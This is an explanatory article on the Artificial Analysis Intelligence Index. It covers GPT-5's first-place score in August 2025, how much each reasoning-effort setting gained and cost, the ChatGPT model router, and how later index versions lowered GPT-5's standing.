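# GPT-5 at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, August 2025

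## What the Intelligence Index measured in early August 2025

OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At high reasoning effort, it immediately took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 68 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis*, 2025). At minimal effort, it scored 44.

The Intelligence Index is a single number meant to represent the general ability of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, calculates it by averaging a model's results on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A reasoning model such as GPT-5 writes out a lot of working, mostly hidden from the user, before it answers. The reasoning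 effort setting controls how much working it writes. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with four levels of reasoning effort: minimal, low, medium and high.

### Artificial Analysis and its independence

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant, and every part of it needed a model that was accurate, fast and cheap enough, but hardly anyone was independently comparing models on all three. The website went public in January 2024. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, Hill-Smith said the company had just over twenty staff.

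The founders decided early on to run every test themselves. AI laboratories choose their own prompts when they report benchmark results, and a helpful prompt can raise a model's score by more than the gap between two rivals. Hill-Smith gives the example of Gemini 1.0 Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam. Google prompted the model more elaborately than was usual for that test so that it would score higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.

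Artificial Analysis provides its public data for free and makes money from two groups of customers. Large companies buy subscriptions, which its *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) advertises as a package of quarterly market reports, survey results, raw data and briefings with the research team. Companies that build AI products commission private benchmarks of their own work. According to Hill-Smith, nobody pays to appear on the public leaderboard. The firm went through AI Grant, a start-up programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and raised its seed round from them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng also has a stake, which his newsletter The Batch disclosed in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

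OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to GPT-5 before the launch, so the firm could publish a full set of results on launch day. A known weakness of early access is that the laboratory sets up a private endpoint, a server connection only the tester can use, and could in principle run a stronger model there than the one it sells to the public. Hill-Smith says the firm guards against this with what it calls its mystery shopper policy. Staff open accounts that don't use the company's domain and run the intelligence and speed tests on the ordinary service, where the laboratory cannot recognise them. The laboratories know about the policy, and Hill-Smith says none has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors cannot cheat.

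That is a decent answer to the worry about swapped models, but nobody can anonymously buy access to a model that is not yet on sale, so a score published on launch day probably comes from the private endpoint until the tests are rerun. The policy also doesn't address commercial conflicts of interest. Some of the companies that pay for private benchmarking may well have models on the public ranking. On this point, readers have to rely on the founders' word and on outsiders' ability to rerun most of the tests, which other researchers wrote and published.

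### How the score is calculated

Artificial Analysis first runs each benchmark under the standard conditions set out in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The page describes current practice, and some details may have been different in August 2025. Every model gets the same instructions, without worked examples. Non-reasoning models run at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the choice of each token, and may write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Reasoning models run at temperature 0.6, unless their developer recommends another value, and may write as much as the developer allows. If a request fails for technical reasons, the software retries it up to 30 times.

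Next comes the score on each benchmark, for which the firm generally uses pass@1, the share of tasks that a model gets right on a single attempt. If the model goes through the whole test several times, every attempt counts separately:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the number of attempts across all repeats. For example, AIME 2025 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and each model attempts the full set ten times. A model that gets 270 of those 300 attempts right scores 90 per cent. The repeats matter because a model's answers can vary between attempts, and on a single pass through 30 problems, one lucky or unlucky answer moves the score by more than three points.

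The last step is to multiply each benchmark score s by a weight w and add up the results:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

The weights add up to 1, so the index stays on the same 0 to 100 scale as the benchmarks. Choosing the weights is a matter of judgement, and it can affect a model's score as much as the model's answers do. In a hypothetical index of two tests, a model with 90 on the easy test and 40 on the hard one would score 52.5 if the easy test carried a quarter of the weight, and 77.5 if it carried three quarters.

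The public methodology omits the weights behind GPT-5's score of 68. Artificial Analysis records only "Updated weightings" in its version history for version 2.2, the one in force that day. The earliest weights it lists are for version 4.0 of January 2026, which had a different set of tests. The entry for version 2.2 also gives no margin of error. The closest available figure is from the Latent Space interview, from the period of version 3, in which Hill-Smith said the firm runs enough repeats to keep the index within plus or minus one point at 95 per cent confidence. If version 2.2 was about as precise, a one-point lead was too small to settle which of two models was better.

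### The eight benchmarks of version 2.2

Artificial Analysis named eight benchmarks in its launch report on GPT-5. Seven came from outside the firm, six of them from researchers and one, AIME, from a school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | What it asks | How the firm grades it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Advanced knowledge across many subjects, with ten options per question | A script picks out the letter of the chosen option |
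| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with four options per question | The same script |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions from many disciplines, some multiple-choice and some with a short exact answer | A second language model compares the answer with the official one |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems in Python from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces | Software extracts the code and checks whether it solves the problem |
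| SciCode | The next function in a multi-step scientific computing problem, with background notes from scientists | Software runs the code |
| AIME 2025 | Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each with a whole number as its answer | A script compares the numbers, with a language model as backup |
| IFBench | Requests with precise instructions for the model to follow | Fixed rules check whether the answer obeys them |
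| AA-LCR | Questions that need evidence from several long documents | A second language model compares the answer with the official one |

Artificial Analysis's version history lists MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench as additions in version 3.0 (September 2025). This is probably a mistake, because both were already in version 2.0 and in the launch report of 7 August.

Three of the eight tests mainly cover knowledge and scientific reasoning, two cover coding, and there is one each for mathematics, following instructions and long documents. In every test the model receives a question and returns an answer, so none measures how well it works as an agent, using tools over many steps to finish a job. OpenAI was promoting GPT-5 for agentic work, and Artificial Analysis wrote at the launch that it would add tests of this work.

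Before a change in August 2026, the grader for Humanity's Last Exam was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could favour other OpenAI models, such as GPT-5. Its instructions give it little opportunity to do so. It must extract the final answer, compare it with the official one and ignore everything else, and it may not try to solve the problem.

AA-LCR, short for Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning, was a new test that the firm had built in-house and announced on 5 August (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It has 100 questions on 30 sets of documents, which average about 100,000 tokens per set. Company reports account for 63 of the questions, and the rest deal with legal texts, government consultations, academic papers and similar documents. A typical task is to compare financial figures across several reports, where no single document contains the answer.

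More than a dozen undergraduates wrote or checked the questions. The writers could test their questions on three older, weaker models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had to make them hard enough for those models to fail. The firm kept the leading models away from the writers so that nobody could tailor a question against one of them. Human testers then answered the questions from the same documents. They typically got 40 to 60 per cent right at the first attempt, but largely agreed with the official answers once they saw them, and each question that stayed in was solved by at least one tester. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 69 per cent, followed by xAI's Grok 4 with 68.

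### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

The firm has rebuilt the index several times. Versions 1.0 to 1.3 ran from January 2024 to 10 February 2025, and for part of that time the firm called it the Quality Index. The early tests included HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that almost every new model, even quite small ones, would now get nearly everything in version 1 right. Such a test is called saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

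Version 2.0 replaced these on 11 February 2025 and lasted almost six months. Five of its seven benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench and SciCode) were still in the index when GPT-5 was released. The other two, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, were mathematics tests. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems at the level of high-school competitions.

On 5 August 2025, version 2.1 of the index dropped both mathematics tests and added AIME 2025 and IFBench. On 6 August, version 2.2 added AA-LCR. Artificial Analysis also reset the weights both times.

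The version history lists no reasons for the changes, but they fit Hill-Smith's general account, in which laboratories work on whatever a test rewards once everyone watches it, and scores can rise faster than the broader ability the test was supposed to indicate. Hill-Smith's example is competition mathematics. Models had become exceptionally good at it, but it had only a loose connection to the work people want from them. Replacing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 also reduced the chance that the problems were in a model's training data, though the newer problems had already been public for about six months.

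### Grok 4 before and after the change

The two revisions lowered Grok 4's score by at least five points without any change to the model. In July 2025 it led the index with 73, ahead of OpenAI's o3-pro with 71 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 70, according to Artificial Analysis's review of the second quarter. On 7 August the firm called GPT-5's 68 a new high, so Grok 4 cannot have scored above 68 on the revised tests. *GPT-5's Mixed Reception*, from the newsletter Towards AI, gives Grok 4's new score as 67, level with o3. The Batch's *GPT-5’s Rough Takeoff, AI Video Blockbusters, India’s Homegrown LLMs, Synthetic Data Generation* gives the same order, with GPT-5 first at high or medium effort and Grok 4 and o3 behind it, although it counts ten benchmarks in the index where Artificial Analysis listed eight.

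Artificial Analysis itself published both scores for another model, DeepSeek R1 0528, the May 2025 release of a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The model scored 68 on version 2.0 but had 59 by 6 August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025). Anyone can download this release, so it is fixed and only the test can have changed. It lost nine points while Grok 4 lost about six, so no single correction converts old scores into new ones.

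The new long-document test, AA-LCR, can hardly have caused Grok 4's fall. Suppose that version 2.2 added AA-LCR and reduced all the other weights in the same proportion. The new score would then be a weighted average of the old score and the AA-LCR result. Since Grok 4 scored 68 per cent on AA-LCR, the addition could only move its index score towards 68. Even with an eighth of the total weight, AA-LCR would have lowered a score of 73 only to about 72.4. Most of the fall must have come from the exchange of tests on 5 August or from uneven changes to the weights.

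GPT-5 thus got its score on a version of the index that was one day old. In the July ranking, a score of 68 would have put it level with DeepSeek R1 and five points behind Grok 4. It came first because the firm had also run its rivals through the revised tests, which is the right comparison. But it led Grok 4 by only about one point, and it took the top two places on AA-LCR, the test added to the index the day before. How much AA-LCR contributed to the lead depends on the missing test weights. There is no sign that the firm chose the test to suit GPT-5, and the way the students wrote the questions makes that less likely, but the margin was so small that a different choice of tests could have produced a different leader.

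## What the tests of GPT-5 found at each reasoning effort

Developers whose software uses GPT-5 through OpenAI's API can set the reasoning effort with a parameter named reasoning_effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that the parameter can be minimal, low, medium or high, with medium as the default. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models already offered low, medium and high. OpenAI added minimal for developers who want a quick answer without much reasoning first.

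Artificial Analysis ran all eight benchmarks at all four settings. The table gives the launch-day scores and the models that the firm placed beside each one. The waiting times are more recent and come from the firm's page *GPT-5*, which it was still updating in November 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Index score, August 2025 | Where the firm placed it | Wait before the answer begins, November 2026 |
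|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68 | Above every other model | 51.6 seconds |
| Medium | 67 | Close to o3 | 28.4 seconds |
| Low | 64 | Between DeepSeek R1 and o3 | 10.5 seconds |
| Minimal | 44 | Close to GPT-4.1 | 2.8 seconds |

GPT-4.1 is an older OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first. Grok 4 and o3 each scored 67, and DeepSeek R1 0528 scored 59.

A contemporary account gives GPT-5 slightly different scores of 69, 68, 63 and 44. The firm may have rerun some tests after the launch, which can easily move a score by a point either way.

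### Reasoning and hardly reasoning

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher at high reasoning effort than at minimal. Going from minimal to low added 20 of those points, low to medium added three, and medium to high added one. Artificial Analysis doesn't class GPT-5 at minimal effort as a reasoning model, because it answers directly, without an extended chain of thought. Most of the 24-point difference is therefore between a model that hardly reasons and one that does.

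OpenAI's launch results suggest which tests caused the drop. They leave out minimal effort but include GPT-4.1, which can serve as a rough stand-in. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, GPT-5 at high effort scored 94.6 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 46.4. The gap was much smaller on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (85.7 against 66.3) and on Humanity's Last Exam (24.8 against 5.4). This makes sense, because a contest problem takes many steps, while a model can sometimes answer a science question from memory. If AIME had an eighth of the weight in the index, its 48-point gap would account for six points of the 24-point drop.

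OpenAI also warned developers that extra reasoning helps some tasks more than others. Raising the effort above low adds little when a model only has to find information in a long text, but it adds "quite a few percentage points" on CharXiv Reasoning, a test of visual reasoning.

### Outside studies of GPT-5 by effort

Several research groups ran GPT-5 at more than one reasoning effort. The most carefully documented comparison is *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025). It used 260 multiple-choice questions from a course for eye doctors, 20 from each of 13 subspecialties. The questions are behind a paywall, so they are less likely than public ones to have been in the training data. Each model answered every question once.

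GPT-5 answered 247 questions correctly at low effort (95.0 per cent), 248 at medium (95.4 per cent) and 251 at high (96.5 per cent). OpenAI's o3 answered 249 correctly at high effort, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's result at the same effort (P = 0.87).

In a trial run on 26 questions, reported in Antaki and colleagues' preprint (2025), GPT-5 got 22 right at minimal effort, 26 at low, 25 at medium and 24 at high. The researchers left minimal effort out of the full test because it did worst, and they noted that it produced no reasoning tokens. Low, medium and high ranked in the reverse order in the full test, which shows how unreliable a small sample is.

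Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, compared all four settings on visual puzzles about space and shape. GPT-5 scored 48.3 per cent at minimal effort, 54.2 at low, 56.8 at medium and 52.5 at high. The score fell at high effort because GPT-5 ran over the time or token limit on 28 questions, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those questions, it scored 68.9 per cent at high effort, but that figure is too high because the unfinished questions were probably among the hardest. The percentages imply a set of 118 questions, so GPT-5 answered seven more correctly at low effort than at minimal, and three more at medium than at low. The 5.9-point gain from minimal to low was much smaller than the 20-point gain on the Intelligence Index, even though scores on this test had plenty of room to rise.

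Two other studies found small gains at a high price:

- *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) used a new university entrance exam, to rule out that the models had seen the problems in training. The best combination of settings got everything right, two to three points more than GPT-5 typically got at medium effort. Maximum effort used roughly four to five times as many tokens.
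- *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) had models judge how thoroughly software tests cover what they are supposed to check. At low effort GPT-5 was 1.53 percentage points less accurate than at high effort, and cost 70 per cent less. With GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version, low effort was actually 7.31 points more accurate than high.

The eye questions and the Korean exam were almost too easy for GPT-5, so they left little room for extra effort to help and are weak evidence about hard problems. But all these results fit the pattern in the index, where the steps above low effort bring only small gains. The pattern also seems to have lasted. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), two GPT-5.6 models again gained most from the step between no reasoning and low effort.

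### What the extra effort costs

GPT-5 generated 82 million output tokens to complete the index at high effort, about 23 times the 3.5 million it generated at minimal effort. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens, so the output cost about $820 at high effort and $35 at minimal.

The real bills were higher. Artificial Analysis' token counts leave out repeated runs, according to its later page *GPT-5 (high) vs. GPT-5 (high)*, and input costs extra. The documents for the 100 AA-LCR questions alone come to about 10 million input tokens, or $12.50 at OpenAI's price of $1.25 per million. That hardly matters at high effort, but at minimal effort it adds more than a third to the cost of the output.

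The text of the launch article gives token counts only for minimal and high effort, and those for low and medium appear only in its charts, but they can be roughly estimated from the eye study. In that study, GPT-5 wrote an average of 222 output tokens per question at low effort, 487 at medium and 1,137 at high. If the proportions were the same on the index, low effort would have used about 16 million tokens and medium about 35 million, at a cost of roughly $160 and $350. Each index point gained from minimal to low would then have cost about $6, each point from low to medium about $60, and the single point from medium to high about $470. The eye questions are short and fairly easy for GPT-5, so the true figures could be quite different, but the cost per point would rise steeply on any plausible estimate.

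At high effort, GPT-5 used 64 per cent more tokens than o3 (50 million), but fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (98 million) and DeepSeek R1 0528 (99 million). At minimal effort, it scored about the same as GPT-4.1 while using substantially fewer tokens.

The comparison with o3 seems to contradict OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), in which OpenAI said that GPT-5 with thinking performs better than o3 with 50 to 80 per cent fewer output tokens. The effort setting probably explains part of the discrepancy. In the eye study, o3 at high effort wrote 595 tokens per question. GPT-5 at medium effort wrote 18 per cent fewer and was almost as accurate. At high effort, the setting that took first place on the index, GPT-5 wrote nearly twice as many tokens as o3.

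Answers also take longer to start at high effort. In the table above, the wait is almost 19 times as long as at minimal effort and nearly twice as long as at medium. It was even longer at launch, when *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article in The Batch, put it at 72 seconds. Artificial Analysis calculates the thinking time in these figures from the average amount of reasoning over 60 varied prompts, so a hard question can take much longer and an easy one much less.

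### How large the lead was

GPT-5's lead of about one point is even less certain than the firm's margin of error suggests. That margin, plus or minus one point, applies to a single score. The margin for the difference between two scores is larger, √(1² + 1²) or about 1.4 points if the errors are independent. GPT-5's lead and the gap between medium and high effort are both within that margin. The three-point gap between low and medium effort is probably real, and the 20-point gap between minimal and low certainly is.

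Rounding adds to the uncertainty. Scores of 68 and 67 can stand for a true gap of almost nothing or almost two points.

GPT-5 had a clearer lead on AA-LCR, where its medium setting ranked second, behind its high setting. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 (medium)*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists a score of 72.8 per cent for medium effort as of March 2026, nearly four points above o3's 69 per cent. AA-LCR makes up an eighth of the index, so a four-point lead on it would add half a point to the index score, about half of GPT-5's overall lead over o3.

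The real weight may be close to an eighth. The same page lists GPT-5's medium-effort results on all eight launch tests, from 23.5 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam to 91.7 per cent on AIME 2025. Their simple average is 67.6, slightly above the 67 that Artificial Analysis reported. This is only weak evidence of equal weights, because unequal weights could produce the same total and the firm may have rerun some tests by March.

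GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 in OpenAI's own tests, by 5.7 points on AIME, 2.4 on GPQA Diamond and 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, but OpenAI set the conditions for those tests.

Results outside the index were mixed. GPT-5 took first place at launch on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It was behind Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a pair of tests of abstract reasoning with visual puzzles. The Batch reports that GPT-5 at high effort scored 65.7 per cent on the first version, compared with 66.7 per cent for Grok 4, and 9.9 per cent on the harder second version, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4.

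Artificial Analysis wrote that GPT-5 set a new standard, but that its gain over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On this evidence, GPT-5 was probably a little better than o3 overall.

### Why ChatGPT users often met a weaker model

Artificial Analysis ranked first the model OpenAI sold to developers, at a setting the developer had to choose. According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT instead used a program called a router to choose, for each message, between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, for harder ones. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller "mini" models took over when users reached their usage limits. Paying users could also select GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

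William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of using several models behind one product had been around since about 2018. But this design meant that a benchmark score for "GPT-5" could differ greatly from the performance a ChatGPT user got. OpenAI acknowledged this in a note on its own test results, which it had obtained at high effort, calling that setting the upper bound of what a user might experience in ChatGPT.

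The router was broken for part of launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, in a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). Altman promised to adjust when the router switches models, show users which model was answering, and make thinking easier to turn on manually. He also doubled message limits for Plus subscribers and let them go back to GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) adds that he pledged more access to reasoning.

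Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, objected to the design itself, which a repair would not change. In a post that Willison quoted on 9 August, he complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. They could avoid this only by paying and knowing to pick GPT-5 Thinking or Pro. As evidence, he pointed to the Artificial Analysis ranking, where GPT-5 was first at high effort and below GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

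The score of 44 is only a rough guide to what ChatGPT's fast model could do, because OpenAI told developers that GPT-5 at minimal effort is a different model from the non-reasoning one in ChatGPT, which the API offers separately as gpt-5-chat-latest. Antaki and colleagues seem to have assumed the two were the same when they suggested that minimal effort switches to the "nonthinking variant". Mollick's main point still holds whatever the fast model would have scored, since users could not tell from the name "GPT-5" whether they were getting a reasoning model.

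Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, which kept the router, and two manual modes, Fast and Thinking, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* quotes Altman's announcement, which also set a limit of 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking. In September 2025, OpenAI added a control for how long the model thinks, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

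Despite its faults, the router led many more people to use reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the share of users who used reasoning rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 per cent on Plus.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan to reasoning. Their default became the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents as a way to save money. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API. Since 28 April 2026, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers have been able to set the thinking effort in the menu where they choose the model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

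## How the index and GPT-5's score changed after August 2025

Artificial Analysis replaced version 2.2 of the Intelligence Index less than four weeks after GPT-5 came first on it, and has revised the index many times since. By the end of October 2026 it had dropped all eight tests used to calculate GPT-5's score of 68, although one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, continues in a revised form. Over the same period, GPT-5's score fell to an estimated 23 because the firm kept replacing tests that the best models had nearly mastered with harder ones.

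### Agent tasks in version 3.0

Artificial Analysis added the index's first two tests of agentic work in version 3.0, on 2 September 2025, and kept the existing eight tests. In Terminal-Bench Hard, a model uses a computer's command line for jobs such as recovering a password or modernising a COBOL program. In τ²-Bench Telecom, it works as a phone company's support agent while a second language model plays the customer. The model passes if the customer's problem is fixed at the end, for example if mobile data works again.

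GPT-5 at high effort still scored 68 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025). Grok 4 dropped to 65, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60. GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 therefore grew from about one point to three, which is more than the margin of error can explain. The firm also changed the weights, so the new tests may not be the only reason for the change.

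### Version 4.0 and the fall from 73 to 50

By December 2025 the best models scored 73 on version 3.0 of the index. Version 4.0 followed in January 2026 and lowered the top score to 50.

Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, which VentureBeat attributed to saturation. AIME 2025 had been in the index for only five months. Three harder tests took their place:

- **GDPval-AA** has models produce documents, slides, spreadsheets and other work from 44 occupations.
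- **AA-Omniscience** has 6,000 factual questions. Half of its weight in the index depends on how many a model gets right, and half on how rarely it guesses when it doesn't know.
- **CritPt** consists of unpublished physics problems by more than 50 researchers, at about the level of a first project for a graduate student. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 11.5 per cent.

GDPval-AA has no answer key, so a language model compares two models' work without being told which model produced which. The results of many comparisons give each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The index converts the rating into a score with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. GPT-5.2 led with an Elo of 1442, which converts to 0.471, or 47 on the index's 0-to-100 scale.

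At medium effort, GPT-5 averaged 83 per cent on the three tests that the firm removed and 60 per cent on the other seven tests of version 3.0, according to results that Dataconomy republished in March 2026. Removing the three tests alone would have lowered a simple average of its results from 66.5 to 59.5. Its index score under version 4.0 was 42, so most of the drop came from the new tests and the new weights.

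### Private tests and the weights of version 5.0.1

In version 4.1, released on 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it was saturated and switched to harder editions of its agent tests. It then planned to make no more changes to the index until version 5. By September it thought models were improving too fast to wait, and it released versions 4.2 and 4.3 within days of each other.

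Version 4.2 removed GPQA Diamond, which was also saturated, and added two tests of office work, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 replaced two of the agent tests. The firm also wanted to stop laboratories from gaming the index. Public questions and answers can get into a model's training data by accident, or a laboratory can train on them deliberately. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 per cent. That share rose to 45 per cent in version 4.3 and 60 per cent in version 5.0, which came out on 27 October 2026.

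Version 5.0 removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, and added two tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. It also brought in revised editions of Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Version 5.0.1, in November, only improved the grading of CritPt. Its weights, from the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, are:

| Category | Test | Weight | What a model has to do | Private |
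|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Complete 91 tasks from long business projects, using large collections of files | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out 657 office workflows across simulated business apps | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make 132 changes to open-source software that a maintainer would accept | Yes |
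| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Finish 66 jobs on the command line | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out 70 scientific research tasks on the command line | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% (accuracy 10%, not guessing 5%) | Answer 3,000 factual questions | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 expert questions from a refined Humanity's Last Exam | No |

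Five of the nine tests now measure agentic work, and they carry 60 per cent of the weight.

Even a very hard test such as CritPt can quickly become too easy for leading models. Nine months after GPT-5.2 led with 11.5 per cent, seven leading models could solve 30 of the 70 problems in the revised edition on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis kept only the other 40, and GPT-6 Astra solved 72 per cent of those. The firm now lets models run code while working on the problems, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

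Private tests make cheating harder, but they also mean that other researchers can no longer fully reproduce the tests behind 60 per cent of the score. They have to trust Artificial Analysis and its partners, such as Cognition, which created FrontierCode and sells AI coding agents. The questions are not completely secret either, because Artificial Analysis has to send them to a laboratory's servers to test its model.

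### GPT-5's score under each version

The table compares GPT-5's score at high effort with the leader's in the index versions where GPT-5 has a score. It omits version 4.2, which lasted only a few days.

| Version | Introduced | Leading score | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | August 2025 | 68 (GPT-5) | 68 |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | 68 (GPT-5), rising to 73 by December | 68 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 50 (GPT-5.2) | 44.6 |
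| 4.1 | June 2026 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 35 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 23 (estimate) |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | None published |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | None published |

Design for Online's *OpenAI*, a third-party page that republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists GPT-5's score as 44.6. That is 23 points below its score on version 3.0, but the top score also fell by 23 points, from 73 to 50. GPT-5 was about five points behind the leader on both versions, as one would expect if the tests had become harder and the model had stayed the same.

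GPT-5 then fell further behind as newer models overtook it and Artificial Analysis gave more weight to the long agentic tasks those models were built for. It was 25 points behind the leader under version 4.1 of the index and about 30 points behind under version 4.3.

The score of 23 comes from Artificial Analysis' Portuguese-language page *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do GPT-5 (High)* as it stood on 25 October 2026. That was two days before version 5.0 of the index, so the score belongs to version 4.3. Artificial Analysis marks it as an estimate. The same page gives a median of 27 for models in GPT-5's price range, which means that GPT-5 was below the median for its price fourteen months after it topped the index.

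Comparing scores from different versions of the index can mislead. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 (high) vs. o1* gives OpenAI's older o1 an estimated score of 23 under version 4.1, 12 points below GPT-5's score under the same version. GPT-5 later scored 23 under version 4.3, and comparing that score with o1's would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 was no better.

GPT-5 has no published score under version 5.0.1 of the index. On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the model as deprecated and showed no index score for any of its four effort settings.

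### The models that led after GPT-5

GPT-5 lost first place in November 2025, after about three months, most likely to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in the middle of that month. GPT-5.1 scored 70 at high effort, according to the news site Aigazine. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came out a few days after GPT-5.1 and scored 73, and GPT-5.2 matched that score in December.

Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led the index. GPT-5.2 was first when version 4.0 came out, but The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* called the result a three-way tie because Claude Opus 4.5 was one point behind and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was two. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in February 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was ahead in March. GPT-5.5 led for a time in the spring. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, but it was unavailable when version 4.1 came out a week later, so Claude Opus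 4.8 was the highest-ranked model people could use.

In September, changes to the index's tests erased Claude Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra entered two days later with 61, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). After versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the index, both scored 53. Version 4.3 included two new tests on which GPT-6 Astra did particularly well. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 59 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis.

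Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch of version 5.0 with 58, although it came first on only three of the nine tests and five other models led the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon soon overtook it with 60, and Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 65. GPT-6.2 Astra has been second since 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same article puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra, or at about 62. Artificial Analysis had announced no new leader by 1 December.

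### Effort settings and cost per task in 2026

Reasoning effort affects the ranking more than it did when GPT-5 came out. At launch, raising GPT-5's effort above low added only four points to its score. Under version 5.0 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, the highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its low-effort score is one point below the max-effort score of Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller Anthropic model.

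The tests explain part of this change. When version 5.0 replaced version 4.3, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest scores grew from 10 to 20 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 20 to 29. The models and settings were the same, so the new tests and weights must have caused the increase. Extra reasoning probably helps more on long tasks than on short questions, because long tasks require a model to plan its work and notice its own mistakes.

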